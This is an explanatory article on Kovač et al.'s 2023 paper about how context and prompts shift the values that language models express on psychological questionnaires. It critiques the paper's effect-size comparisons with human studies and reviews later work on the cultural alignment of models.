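# "Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives" (Kovač et al., 2023)

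## What the paper argues and how it measures a model's values

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. In 2022 and 2023, researchers began giving these models psychological questionnaires designed for people. *Who is GPT-3?* (Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg, 2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a personality inventory and a values scale, and reported the results as the model's personality and values. *Is GPT-3 a Psychopath?* (Li et al., 2022) found that the models it tested scored above the human average on "dark" traits such as narcissism.

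*Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (Kovač et al., 2023) argues that it is a mistake to think of a model as an individual with values of its own. The psychologists who wrote the questionnaires used to measure values could assume that a person would answer in much the same way a week later or in a different context. A model's answers were less stable. They changed when a chess game or a grammar correction came before the question, or when the question was placed inside a C++ file. Some of these changes were larger than those psychologists have recorded in people over eight years of early adulthood.

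Researchers still give language models questionnaires written for humans, a practice Kovač et al. criticised. *GYROval* (2026) counts fourteen instruments for eliciting a value or cultural orientation from language models, and five of them simply administer such questionnaires.

Everyone in this dispute accepts that a model can play a pirate on request. They disagree about whether a questionnaire given without assigning a role measures the model's own character or just another role it can play.

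### Many perspectives in one model

One reason to expect context to matter is that a model learns from text by many kinds of writers, including novelists, programmers, preachers and people arguing on forums. To predict the next word well, it has to use the preceding words as evidence of what kind of document this is and what kind of writer produced it. "The most important thing in life is" ends differently in a sermon than in an investment newsletter. The model continues a questionnaire item in the same way it continues any other text. Developers then train the model further to answer as a helpful assistant, which makes one kind of continuation far more common, but the rest of the context still affects every answer.

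Kovač and colleagues use *perspective* to mean the standpoint that a context leads a model to write from. It may belong to a person or a culture, but a code file or a computer log also counts as a perspective. They argue that a model holds many perspectives at once and that a prompt brings out one of them. An *unexpected perspective shift* is a change in the values a model expresses, as measured by its questionnaire answers, after a change of context that seems unrelated to values. *Perspective controllability* is how much higher a model scores on the values it was told to express than on the others, and it varied widely among the sixteen models in the paper.

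It follows that no prompt is neutral. A bare question is still a context, and the answers to it are no more the model's real ones than the answers to any other prompt. *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) gives a recent example. It tested JEV, a model that returns a probability for each answer option and never writes text, on a questionnaire about national culture. Some requests described a Saudi or an American respondent, and others described no one. When no one was described, the answers were closer to those of the American personas than to those of the Saudi ones in 15 of 16 combinations of language and request format. In the exception, an Arabic version that asked which answer "the respondent" would choose, they were about halfway between. The wording of the request therefore affected the answers even when it described no respondent.

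The word "superposition" comes from quantum mechanics, in which a particle can be in a combination of states until a measurement yields one of them. Before the prompt, a model likewise has only a range of possible answers, and the question and the text around it help determine which one it gives. The comparison is helpful in one respect, because it discourages readers from asking which values the model had before the prompt.

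Beyond that point, the analogy with quantum physics is less helpful. Quantum states can cancel each other out, but a model's probabilities for the next word are ordinary probabilities, which can't. Measuring a particle changes it, whereas a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, so an experimenter can open a fresh session and ask again. A prompt also doesn't usually leave only one perspective. It makes some perspectives more likely and others less likely, and a longer conversation may narrow the range further.

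Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, use "superposition" differently. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic use it to mean that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap. Kovač and colleagues rely entirely on models' answers and make no claim about what happens inside a model.

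### Agents, characters and perspectives

Jacob Andreas had proposed a similar idea in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). He argued that a model trained on documents by many authors has no single set of beliefs, but can infer from a passage the beliefs and goals of whoever might have written it, and continue accordingly. He illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia whose authors disagree about the facts. A network trained on all the articles generates articles that contradict one another, but each article tends to stay consistent with the beliefs its opening implies.

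*Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) similarly describes a chatbot as a superposition of characters. It compares the chatbot to a player of twenty questions who never picks an object. When a user asks it to reveal the object, the chatbot names one that fits its answers so far, but it may name a different one that fits equally well if the user regenerates the reply.

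Kovač and colleagues say that their notion of a perspective is broader than role play. A perspective need not be a character, which matters to their argument because the answers also changed when the context was a C++ file or a configuration file, and neither is a role in any ordinary sense. They also use the idea differently from Andreas and Shanahan's group, who were explaining how models behave and how to talk about them. Kovač's group used it to challenge a method of measurement, because if each context brings out a different writer, a score from one context describes only one writer.

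If any change of context counts as a change of perspective, then any change in the model's answers will confirm the metaphor, even one that occurs because an odd format makes the model worse at filling in questionnaires. "Superposition of perspectives" is therefore better treated as a way of describing results than as a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. Experiments can test narrower and more useful questions: how much the answers change, in which contexts, and whether anyone could have predicted the change.

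### The three questionnaires

| Questionnaire | What it scores | What it was designed to describe | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) | Schwartz's ten personal values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence, universalism | A person | "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him" |
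| Values Survey Module (VSM) | Hofstede's six cultural dimensions: power distance, individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation, indulgence | A national sample, compared with others | "How proud are you to be a citizen of your country?" |
| International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) | The Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism, openness to experience | A person | Being "the life of the party" |

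The PVQ gives respondents short portraits of people and asks how similar each person is to them, on a six-point scale from "Not like me at all" to "Very much like me". Two of the values it measures are easy to confuse. Benevolence concerns the welfare of people one is close to, while universalism concerns the welfare of all people and of nature.

The VSM needs more care. Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) has 24 scored questions, each with five answers, and many of them presuppose a life: a state of health, a country to be proud of. Four questions feed each dimension. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning* (2025) sets out the formula for power distance, the degree to which less powerful people expect and accept that power is unequal:

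Power distance = 35 × (m07 − m02) + 25 × (m20 − m23) + C

Each m is the average answer to the question with that number, and C is a constant researchers choose to shift the scale. Kovač and colleagues set it to zero. Question 7 asks how important it is to be consulted by your boss, from 1 for "of utmost importance" to 5 for very little, so a country whose people care less about being consulted gets a higher score.

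The large multipliers do no harm with a few hundred respondents per country, because the averages move by fractions of a point, but they are a problem with a single respondent. Someone who changes only their answer to question 7, from "very important" to "of little importance", adds 70 points to the score. That is more than the published gap of 55 points between Saudi Arabia and the United States on this dimension, as reported by Asseri and Asseri. The appendix of the Kovač paper also lists both multipliers for this dimension as 35, while the formula has 35 and 25. If the scores were computed with the appendix's multipliers, the second pair of questions counted 1.4 times as much as it should have.

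The people responsible for the VSM insist that it should not be used on a single respondent. In *Contact*, a page of the official site, Gert Jan Hofstede compares an individual's culture score to an individual's average age, since only a group can have either. He also rules out computing scores for one country alone. In an earlier notice on the site, *VSM 2013 now also in Slovenian* (2018), he urged readers to spread the word that the VSM is not an individual-level questionnaire. The module's creator, Geert Hofstede, insisted on matched samples, which are groups of people alike in every measurable way except nationality, and warned that new samples should not be expected to reproduce the published country scores. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) gives the minimum as 20 respondents in each of ten populations, and Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, cite the manual's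 recommendation of 50 respondents.

This is awkward for a paper about cultural perspectives, though the method has a possible defence. Kovač and colleagues run each questionnaire 50 times per context with the answer options shuffled, and they treat those runs as the counterpart of human participants. One could then treat the contexts as countries, matched in everything except the surrounding text. Subtracting one context's score from another's would at least be legitimate, since the constant C cancels. But the 50 runs differ only in the order of the answer options, and no context in the experiments on unrelated text is a country. The case for grouping the four questions behind a dimension is that their national averages rise and fall together, and Kovač and colleagues give no evidence that the same holds across chess games and C++ files.

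It is unclear whether Hofstede's six scales are reliable even for comparing countries. Gerlach and Eriksson gave three of them to 22,863 people in 57 countries and computed Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the answers to a scale's questions vary together. The usual minimum is 0.70, but they got 0.04 for individualism, 0.31 for indulgence and −0.71 for power distance. Their country scores correlated only weakly with Hofstede's published ones.

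A VSM result from a model shows that its answers to 24 questions about work and life depend on context, but reading that result as a position on a map of cultures would be a stretch. "Cultural" in the title makes most sense as a description of the perspectives' source, which is text by people of many cultures. Unlike the VSM, the PVQ and the IPIP were built to score individuals. The PVQ results support the paper's argument more strongly than the IPIP results, because the personality traits measured by the IPIP shifted less.

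### One measurement from start to finish

To test the model with hip-hop, for example, the experimenters give it an encyclopedia paragraph on the genre's history, followed by the PVQ's instructions. They change the instructions to say "select an option" because the original asks people to put an X in a box. The prompt then describes one person, a man who thinks people should adapt to nature, and lists six possible answers, lettered A to F. The experimenters take the letter to which the model gives the highest probability and convert it to a number from 1 to 6. They repeat this for each portrait, using the same paragraph but leaving out the model's earlier answers.

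After the last portrait, the experimenters combine the answers for each value into a score. They then run the whole questionnaire again with the options in another order, so "Very much like me" may move from F to D. This guards against the known tendency of language models to favour a letter or position regardless of the text next to it. Six options allow 720 orders, and the standard procedure uses 50 of them per context. With the PVQ's 40 portraits, measuring hip-hop's effect on values therefore takes 2,000 separate questions, and the experimenters repeat the process for jazz, gospel and the other genres.

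Asking each question separately keeps a model's earlier answers from influencing later ones, but people filling in a questionnaire remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent with them. Miotto and colleagues found that GPT-3's value scores resembled those of human samples only when the prompt included its previous answers. Some of the incoherence in a model's profile may therefore come from asking the questions separately.

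Because only the most likely letter counts, a model almost evenly split between "Like me" and "Somewhat like me" gets the same score as one that is nearly certain of the same answer. A small change in context can also switch the split model's answer. Averaging over 50 orders reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With JEV, Asseri and Asseri avoid it by averaging over the probabilities of all five answers, so a small change in those probabilities changes the score only slightly.

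### Publication history

Grgur Kovač was a doctoral student in the Flowers team at Inria, the French national computer science institute, when the first version of the paper appeared in July 2023. The third version, from November 2023, puts the unexpected shifts first and the controllability experiments second. The project page has the same emphasis, and its subtitle describes the unexpected shift as "a pitfall of using psychological tools" on language models.

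The 2023 paper had no later journal or conference version, and Kovač lists it as a preprint on a publication list that predates the thesis defence. A successor study of how stable expressed values are appeared in the journal *PLOS ONE* in August 2024. The 2023 paper became chapter 3 of Kovač's doctoral thesis, *Building, evaluating and understanding socio-cultural AI* (Kovač, 2025), defended at the University of Bordeaux on 5 November 2025. The chapter moves the comparisons with human studies, and those between models, from the appendix to the main text. One of the thesis's two referees was Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, who led one of the studies whose interpretation the preprint had questioned.

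## Experiments in which unrelated text changed the answers

Kovač and colleagues ran their main experiments on gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the March 2023 version of the model behind ChatGPT. They surrounded the questionnaire items with text that seemed unrelated to values, varied that text in three ways, and measured how much the scores changed.

### Conversations, file formats and music

In the first experiment, each questionnaire item came at the end of a short conversation between two models. ChatGPT was the chatbot and had no special instructions, while GPT-4 was instructed to simulate a human using a chatbot. The simulated user set the topic by opening with a chess move, a question about the Battle of Hastings, an invitation to write a poem together, a sentence to check for grammar, or a request for a joke. After five more messages, the user sent the questionnaire item. The chess conversation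 contains only six moves.

The second experiment changed only the format of the question, which appeared as a chat message, a TOML file (a plain-text format for program settings), Python or C++ code, or LaTeX (a typesetting language for scientific papers). The Python version stores the portrait as text and the six answers as a lettered list. The code stops just as it is about to look up an answer, and the model supplies the letter.

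For the third experiment, Kovač's group put the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each item. The six articles covered classical music, heavy metal, hip-hop, jazz, reggae and gospel. All three experiments used the standard 50 shuffled runs per context.

### Which scores changed

For each value, Kovač and colleagues ran a one-way analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages for the different contexts differ by more than the variation among the 50 runs would produce by chance. Because running more tests makes a false positive more likely, they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving 0.005 for the ten PVQ values and 0.0083 for the six VSM dimensions.

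The topic of conversation and the format of the question each had a significant effect on all ten personal values and all six cultural dimensions. The music paragraphs affected every personal value except power, and every cultural dimension except power distance and masculinity. In pairwise comparisons, indulgence was higher after the joke than after the grammar correction, and benevolence, universalism and self-direction were lower in the C++ format than in the chat format.

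These tests show that the effects are reliable, but not that they are large. Shuffling the answer options again takes only computing time, and with enough shuffles even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant.

Some of the texts were also more related to values than they look. Schwartz's definition of tradition includes accepting the customs of one's religion, and the model scored higher on tradition after the paragraph on gospel, which is church music, than after any of the other five. Universalism includes caring for nature, and the model scored higher on it after the poem, which is about birdsong, rivers and mountains, than after any other conversation.

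Partway through the joke conversation, GPT-4 stops playing the human user and writes that, as an AI chatbot, it has no personal needs or tasks. The questionnaire item two messages later is about how much a person who likes new ideas is "like you". The reminder that one speaker is a machine has nothing to do with jokes, but it could well affect the answer.

Other shifts are harder to explain this way. Conformity was much higher after the grammar correction than after the chess moves, and few people would have predicted that direction. Rule-following doesn't readily explain the difference, because both grammar and chess involve following rules.

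### The comparison with people

To judge how large the changes were, Kovač and colleagues compared them with changes that psychologists had measured in people. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues gave the PVQ to 270 young adults three times over eight years (*Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, 2016), and followed 382 children for two years from the age of ten (*Stability and change of basic personal values in early adolescence*). Ralph Sundberg tested Swedish soldiers before and after six months in Afghanistan.

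The other two studies tried to change people's values. Döring and Hillbrink (2015), in *Into the wild?*, showed German teenagers 33 minutes of a film about a young man who leaves home to live outdoors. Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014), in *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, gave students half an hour of exercises meant to make them value helping others. The largest effect came from a version in which students read that people are more compassionate than most of us realise.

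Cohen's d measures change as the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. In people, the largest d was 0.53, both for the rise in conformity between ages 20 and 28 and for the rise in benevolence after the reading. In ChatGPT, the largest was 5.86, for power, between the chat and C++ formats. Every pair of contexts in all three experiments produced at least one d above 0.53.

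The sizes of these numbers are comparable, but their signs are not. In the human rows of the published table, a positive d means that a value became more important. The ChatGPT rows appear to subtract the second context from the first, so a positive d means that the value became less important. For example, benevolence has a d of +4.00 for "chat – C++", although it was lower in C++. Likewise, the −5.86 for power means that power became more important.

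A second measure, ipsative stability, is the correlation between an individual's rankings of its ten values on two occasions. A correlation of 1 means the order of priorities stayed the same, and 0 means the first ranking does not help predict the second.

| Change | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| People, from age 20 to 28 | 0.59 |
| Children, from age 10 to 12 | 0.66 |
| Soldiers, six months in Afghanistan | 0.75 |
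| ChatGPT, chat to C++ | 0.05 |
| ChatGPT, grammar correction to joke | 0.40 |
| ChatGPT, gospel to heavy metal | 0.77 |
| ChatGPT, chat to TOML file | 0.86 |

The lowest figure for any pair of music paragraphs is 0.77. A paragraph about music thus changed individual scores, but the model's order of priorities remained about as stable as a soldier's over a tour of duty.

Of the 35 pairs of contexts, 11 fell below 0.59, the figure for the young adults. Four of the 11 involve the joke conversation, and the other seven involve C++ or Python. Without those three contexts, no pair falls below 0.68. The claim that the order of a model's values can change more between contexts than a person's does over eight years of early adulthood therefore depends on those three contexts.

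### Weaknesses of the comparison

Cohen's d divides the change in the average score by the spread of scores around the average. In a study of people, that spread comes from differences between people. ChatGPT's scores vary because the answer options were presented in different orders, so if the order has little effect on its answers, the spread is small and d becomes large.

Suppose a film raises a group's average score for benevolence from 4.2 to 4.5, and the standard deviation within the group is 0.7. Then d is 0.3 divided by 0.7, or 0.43. If a chess game raised a model's average by the same amount, but the standard deviation across its 50 runs was 0.1, d would be 3.

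The paper's other experiments allow a rough estimate of how much the small spread across shuffles inflates d. In the experiments where Kovač and colleagues told the same version of ChatGPT which values to express, the variance across shuffles implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 to 0.6 points on the six-point scale, assuming they rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, as they did elsewhere in those experiments. The teenagers in the film study differed from one another by about 0.5 to 1.0 points, depending on the value, so the small spread might double a typical d. Halving 5.86 still leaves a very large effect, but the spread for power in the C++ experiment may have been well below the average, in which case halving would correct too little.

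The human effect sizes weren't all calculated the same way either. Döring and Hillbrink took the difference between two groups' changes over a week and divided it by the spread of those changes. Their d of −0.53 for conformity combines a fall of 0.11 points among the teenagers who saw the film with a rise of 0.17 among those who didn't, so the second group accounts for more than half of the effect.

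Kovač's group concede that treating shuffles as participants is an imperfect analogy. They defend it on the grounds that using many shuffles makes a model's result robust, as testing many people does in psychology. That is a good reason to trust the averages, but it doesn't justify using the spread among shuffles as a unit of measurement. In people, a d of 0.53 means about half of the typical difference between one person and another, and nothing in ChatGPT's runs corresponds to that difference.

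The analogy with people is weakest for rank-order stability, which measures whether the people who score highest on a value at one time still score highest later. For people, the average correlation was 0.57 over two years of childhood and 0.66 over eight years of early adulthood. For ChatGPT, with shuffled orders of the answer options in place of people, it was 0.36 across conversations, 0.37 across formats and 0.54 across music paragraphs. Someone who cares more about tradition than a neighbour does usually has lasting reasons for it, such as upbringing or faith, whereas a shuffled order has none. If the runs that listed "Like me" first always scored highest, the correlation would rise, but only because ChatGPT persistently preferred the first option.

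Kovač and colleagues also reversed the calculation to test whether the contexts keep the same order from one shuffle to the next. A high correlation here means that context has a consistent effect, which is the instability they set out to demonstrate. A model that ignored context would score close to zero. They nevertheless average the two correlations into one measure of stability.

Ipsative stability avoids most of these problems because each run gives its own correlation and the calculation doesn't require variation between individuals. It is the paper's best evidence that some contexts changed ChatGPT's profile more than years of life change a person's.

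The studies of young adults, children and soldiers recorded changes that had lasted until the next measurement, months or years later, whereas ChatGPT's scores changed only while the chess game or the code was in its context. Kovač and colleagues argue that comparing the two if anything favors the model, because war and growing up are far more drastic than a change of file format. But drastic experiences don't necessarily change values. Sundberg's doctoral thesis on the soldiers, *Values and Attitudes across Peace Operations*, predicted that their values would remain stable overall, partly because those values were important to their identity as soldiers.

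Deliberate attempts to change values often succeed, at least in the short run. Russo, Danioni and colleagues reviewed 25 experiments in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* and concluded that such tasks can shift people's reported values. Arieli and colleagues still detected the effect of their exercises four weeks later.

The comparison lacks a group of people who filled in the PVQ after a game of chess or a paragraph about reggae. The nearest equivalent is a more recent study, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), which asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a control group read a fixed text written by AI. The chatbots had instructions not to recommend a decision, and the instructions named no values. Immediately afterwards,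 those who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests, relative to social ones, than the control group did (d between 0.37 and 0.51). The difference had almost vanished by the next task.

People's reported values can therefore also shift briefly after a conversation that doesn't aim to change them. The parallel with models is imperfect, because a dilemma engages people's values in a way that six chess moves do not. Still, it suggests that people and models differ in stability by degree, and that comparing a model's momentary shifts with people's lasting ones exaggerates the difference.

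### What a C++ prompt measures

The largest shifts were in code, and they may reflect how a model completes a program more than they reflect values. Completing a line of code is a different task from answering a question about oneself, and a model may tend to pick certain entries from a list regardless of their meaning.

Two details fit this explanation. The median correlation between the chat and C++ rankings is 0.00, as is the one between C++ and TOML. The correlation would be zero in runs where the model gave every portrait the same answer, if the calculation recorded a missing ranking as zero. The scores for benevolence, universalism and self-direction also fell, while those for power and achievement rose. If the first three were near the top in chat and power near the bottom, all of these scores moved towards the middle, as they would if the model stopped distinguishing between the portraits.

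A fixed preference for one letter can't fully explain the scores, because shuffling the options would then scatter them widely and make d small. For habit to be the explanation, the model would have to favour a particular answer, such as "Somewhat like me", wherever it appeared in the list. If a check showed that portraits describing the same value still received similar answers in C++, the model was still responding to their content.

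Either the model expresses different values in code, or the questionnaire stops measuring values there. In both cases, a questionnaire score from a chat window does not describe the model as a programming assistant.

Studies of newer models point to a similar difference between the effects of irrelevant text and those of a change of task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) note that an earlier study put unrelated text before choices between two outcomes and found that the models' preferences remained coherent. When they instead asked five models to make such choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, the answers changed far more than when they reworded the question. The broad order of the models' priorities held, but the rankings within each category changed considerably.

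### Six models and three measures of stability

Kovač and colleagues repeated the format experiment on six models, including OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Four of the others were openly available: OpenAssistant, the small model Zephyr, and two models that Upstage had built on Meta's LLaMA. The first column of the table below gives the average size of d over all ten values and all ten pairs of formats, so a lower number means a steadier model. In the other two columns, a higher number means a steadier model.

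| Model | Average size of d | Rank-order stability | Ipsative stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 1.40 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 0.95 | **0.50** | 0.24 |
| Upstage LLaMA 2 70B | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Upstage LLaMA 65B | 0.97 | 0.32 | **0.49** |
| OpenAssistant | **0.38** | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

A different model scores best on each measure. GPT-3.5 became more stable between March and June on the first measure and less stable on the third. Zephyr is second best on the first measure and last on the other two. No model reached the young adults' ipsative stability of 0.59, but these averages come from the experiment in which code had such a large effect, and might have been higher for conversations or music.

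A model that fails at the task can also look stable in the first column. If a model always picks option A regardless of the portrait, its scores vary widely from run to run because the options are in a new order each time, but they average out to about the middle of the scale in every context. The difference between contexts is then close to zero and the spread is large, so d is tiny.

Kovač and colleagues knew of the problem and left out the models that had responded least to instructions about values. They kept OpenAssistant, but its low d may still be partly due to noise. In the experiments where the models were told which values to express, the variance of its PVQ scores across shuffles was about seven times that of the March GPT-3.5. If the same was true here, an equal shift in average answers would have given OpenAssistant a d less than half as large as GPT-3.5's.

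More capable models aren't necessarily more consistent. In Trhlik and colleagues' country comparisons, the task changed the choices of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the five models, in 15 of 60 tests. It changed those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most sensitive, in 33.

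## Experiments in which models were told which values to express

In the second half of the paper, Kovač and colleagues deliberately tried to change the values each model expressed. They told it to answer as a person who gives "extremely more importance" to particular values, then checked whether its questionnaire scores reflected them. If a model holds many perspectives, a user should be able to bring one out by asking for it, and perspective controllability measures how well that works.

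### How the controllability score works

On the PVQ, Kovač's group targeted Schwartz's four broader groups of values, one at a time: openness to change (self-direction, stimulation and hedonism), self-enhancement (achievement and power), conservation (conformity, tradition and security) and self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). On the VSM they targeted each of the six cultural dimensions in turn, and on the IPIP each of the five personality traits. They rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1 and calculated:

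Controllability for one target = average score on the targeted values − average score on all the others

A model's overall controllability on a questionnaire is the average over all the targets.

Suppose a model told to express self-enhancement scores 0.9 on power and 0.8 on achievement, an average of 0.85, and averages 0.35 on the other eight values. Its controllability for self-enhancement is 0.85 − 0.35, or 0.50. If its controllability is 0.60 for openness to change, 0.70 for conservation and 0.60 for self-transcendence, its overall PVQ score is the average of the four, 0.60.

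A model would get a perfect score of 1 only if its PVQ answers gave the top mark to every targeted value and the bottom mark to every other one. Real people who care a great deal about power usually care about other things too. A higher score therefore means that the model followed the instruction more strongly, but not that its answers were more like a real person's.

A model that ignores the instruction has the same scores whatever the target. On the IPIP, the formula then adds each trait's score once, when that trait is the target, and subtracts a quarter of it four times, when the other traits are the targets. These cancel, so the model's overall score is exactly zero. The same happens on the VSM, which has six dimensions, because the formula subtracts a fifth of each score five times.

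On the PVQ the cancellation is incomplete, because two of the groups contain three values and the other two contain two. A model that ignored every instruction would therefore score about 0.09 times the gap between its average score on the four values in the smaller groups and its average on the six in the larger ones. A gap of 0.3 would give a score of about 0.03, and no such model could score above 0.09.

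Scores on different questionnaires aren't comparable, even though zero means roughly the same on all three. In Schwartz's theory, self-enhancement conflicts with self-transcendence, and openness to change with conservation. A model playing a power-hungry person will therefore tend to reject the portraits about helping others, which lowers the average its score is measured against. The Big Five traits don't come in opposing pairs, so an extravert can also be conscientious.

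Another reason the VSM is harder is that a model has to know or guess how Hofstede's scheme combines answers. Under the VSM's formula, a respondent with a high score for power distance cares little about being consulted by the boss but a lot about having a boss they can respect.

### Sixteen models and four ways of asking

Kovač and colleagues varied the wording and placement of the instruction. It either addressed the model directly ("You are a person...") or introduced the answers as someone else's ("The following are answers from a person..."). They put it either in the user's message or, if the model had one, in the system message, where developers put standing instructions. They report testing 16 models, but their results list 17. They ran one of the 17 with only ten shuffled orders of the answer options.

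The table gives each model's score with its best method, using the standard 50 shuffles.

| Model | PVQ | VSM | IPIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | **0.681** | 0.184 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 0.680 | 0.196 | **0.400** |
| GPT-4 | 0.518 | 0.258 | 0.376 |
| Upstage LLaMA 65B | 0.520 | **0.265** | 0.388 |
| Upstage LLaMA 2 70B | 0.517 | 0.263 | 0.379 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.548 | 0.117 | 0.248 |
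| OpenAssistant | 0.196 | 0.036 | 0.099 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 0.155 | 0.042 | 0.096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.092 | 0.082 | 0.109 |
| StableVicuna | 0.066 | 0.005 | 0.067 |

Six more models scored below 0.02 on every test: StableLM, two RedPajama models, and OpenAI's older Ada, Babbage and Curie. They either didn't follow the instruction or couldn't answer the questionnaire properly.

The differences between the top models are small. On the IPIP, the June GPT-3.5 wasn't significantly better than GPT-4, the March GPT-3.5 or either Upstage model. The two GPT-3.5 versions were clearly better than the rest only on the PVQ.

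No single way of giving the instruction was best on all three questionnaires. The highest PVQ score came from addressing the model directly in the system message, the highest VSM score from describing someone else in the user's message, and the highest IPIP score from describing someone else in the system message. The choice of method can make a large difference, and Zephyr's PVQ score ranged from 0.38 to 0.55 depending on it. The ranking of methods can also change with the number of shuffles. With ten shuffles, the March GPT-3.5 scored marginally higher on the PVQ when the instruction was in the user's message, but with 50 it scored higher when the instruction was in the system message.

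Kovač and colleagues note that the more controllable models include the GPT models trained with human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained further to give the kind they prefer. But OpenAssistant and StableVicuna were also trained this way and scored low. Two versions of LLaMA 65B provide a more informative comparison. Meta's original scored 0.09 on the PVQ, while the version that Upstage fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 0.52. Both had the same original training, so most of the difference probably comes from Upstage's fine-tuning.

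Kovač's group also compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5. Controllability through the user message mostly fell, for example from 0.64 to 0.55 on the PVQ when the instruction addressed the model directly. Controllability through the system message rose in several settings, for example from 0.56 to 0.62 on the PVQ when the instruction described someone else. They suggest that human-feedback training moved control from the user message to the system message. This is a conjecture, because they compared two finished products that may differ in many ways, not one model before and after a known round of training. Even if the shift is real, it may have another cause.

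Another test varied the strength of the instruction, using "slightly more", "more" or "extremely more" importance. GPT-3.5's PVQ score rose from 0.49 to 0.63 to 0.68, and its scores on the other two questionnaires also rose with each step. OpenAssistant and StableVicuna showed a steady rise on the PVQ and the IPIP but not on the VSM. For GPT-3.5 on the PVQ, "slightly more" already produced more than 70 per cent of the effect of "extremely more", so someone who wanted a model with a mild preference for tradition would probably get a strong one.

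### Naming a culture

Users are more likely to name a kind of person and expect the values to follow than to ask for "high self-enhancement". Kovač and colleagues tried this with characters from *The Lord of the Rings*. As the tyrant Sauron, ChatGPT scored high on power and achievement and low on benevolence and universalism; as the pleasure-loving hobbit Pippin, it scored high on hedonism. They ran the questionnaire only once per character, so the results are mainly illustrative.

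Naming a subject or group in the prompt can also lead a model to express values that the prompt didn't ask for. ChatGPT scored higher on power and achievement when the system message described it as an AI expert in hip-hop, and higher on tradition when the message described it as an expert in gospel or classical music. The model seems to draw on whatever its training text associates with the name, including stereotypes, which becomes a problem when the name is a nationality.

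Early results on nationalities were encouraging. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that the default answers of five models were closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, but that simple changes to the prompt could reproduce meaningful differences between cultures.

A much larger test had more mixed results. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) put 63 questions from the VSM and the World Values Survey, an international survey of values and beliefs, to ten models in 11 languages. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Some prompts asked for a national perspective, such as that of "an American person", while others asked only for that of "a human". For each question or dimension, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté calculated whether the models gave higher answers for countries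 where people also give higher answers.

| Prompt | Average correlation, VSM | Average correlation, World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| In English, naming the culture | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| In the local language, naming the culture | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| In the local language, asking for a human perspective | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Naming the culture helped far more than writing the prompt in its language, and doing both was no better than naming the culture in English. The models did best on individualism, with a correlation of 0.78 for English prompts, and on questions about religion and sex, where countries differ most. On some subjects, such as the importance of politics, the correlation was negative with every kind of prompt.

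These correlations show whether a model puts countries in the right order, but a model can do that and still give every country the wrong score. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' scores for different countries clustered near the middle of the scale, far from the human scores.

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté therefore also compared whole profiles of answers to 23 World Values Survey questions. When an English prompt asked for an Indian perspective, the models' answers correlated at 0.20 with those of people in India and at 0.67 with those of people in Germany. For a Chinese perspective, the correlations were 0.43 with China and 0.75 with Germany. All ten models, including the Chinese ones, leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

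Naming a culture in the prompt sometimes brought the answers closer to those of people from that culture. An Arabic prompt that named no culture produced answers that correlated at 0.26 with those of Egyptians and at 0.69 with those of Germans. An English prompt that named the culture produced answers that correlated at 0.48 with those of Egyptians and at 0.39 with those of Germans.

English may have worked better than the local language because models get much of their information about other cultures from English text, and so from outsiders. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté take this explanation from earlier research, and some of the answers fit it. Answering as a Dutch person, Gemini described an ideal job leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields, and Llama, answering as a Russian, sometimes began with "Comrade". Stereotypes often match the direction of a difference between countries,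 so they could raise the correlations without making the models' portrayals any more accurate.

### Changing only the language

Most people who write to a chatbot in Danish don't mention that they are Danish, so the effect of language alone matters more in everyday use. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this effect in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked models to imagine surveying random people on a topic, counted how many of the invented respondents were in favour, and compared the results with real surveys.

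In Dutch, five of the six models gave answers that were closer to American values than to Dutch ones. This was true of three models in Danish and none in Portuguese. Models that performed better in a language didn't reliably match its speakers' values better. Google's Gemma models showed this pattern, but OpenAI's models showed it only in English, and in Dutch the relationship was negative. The published version of the study adds a third family, the OLMo models, whose results were also inconsistent.

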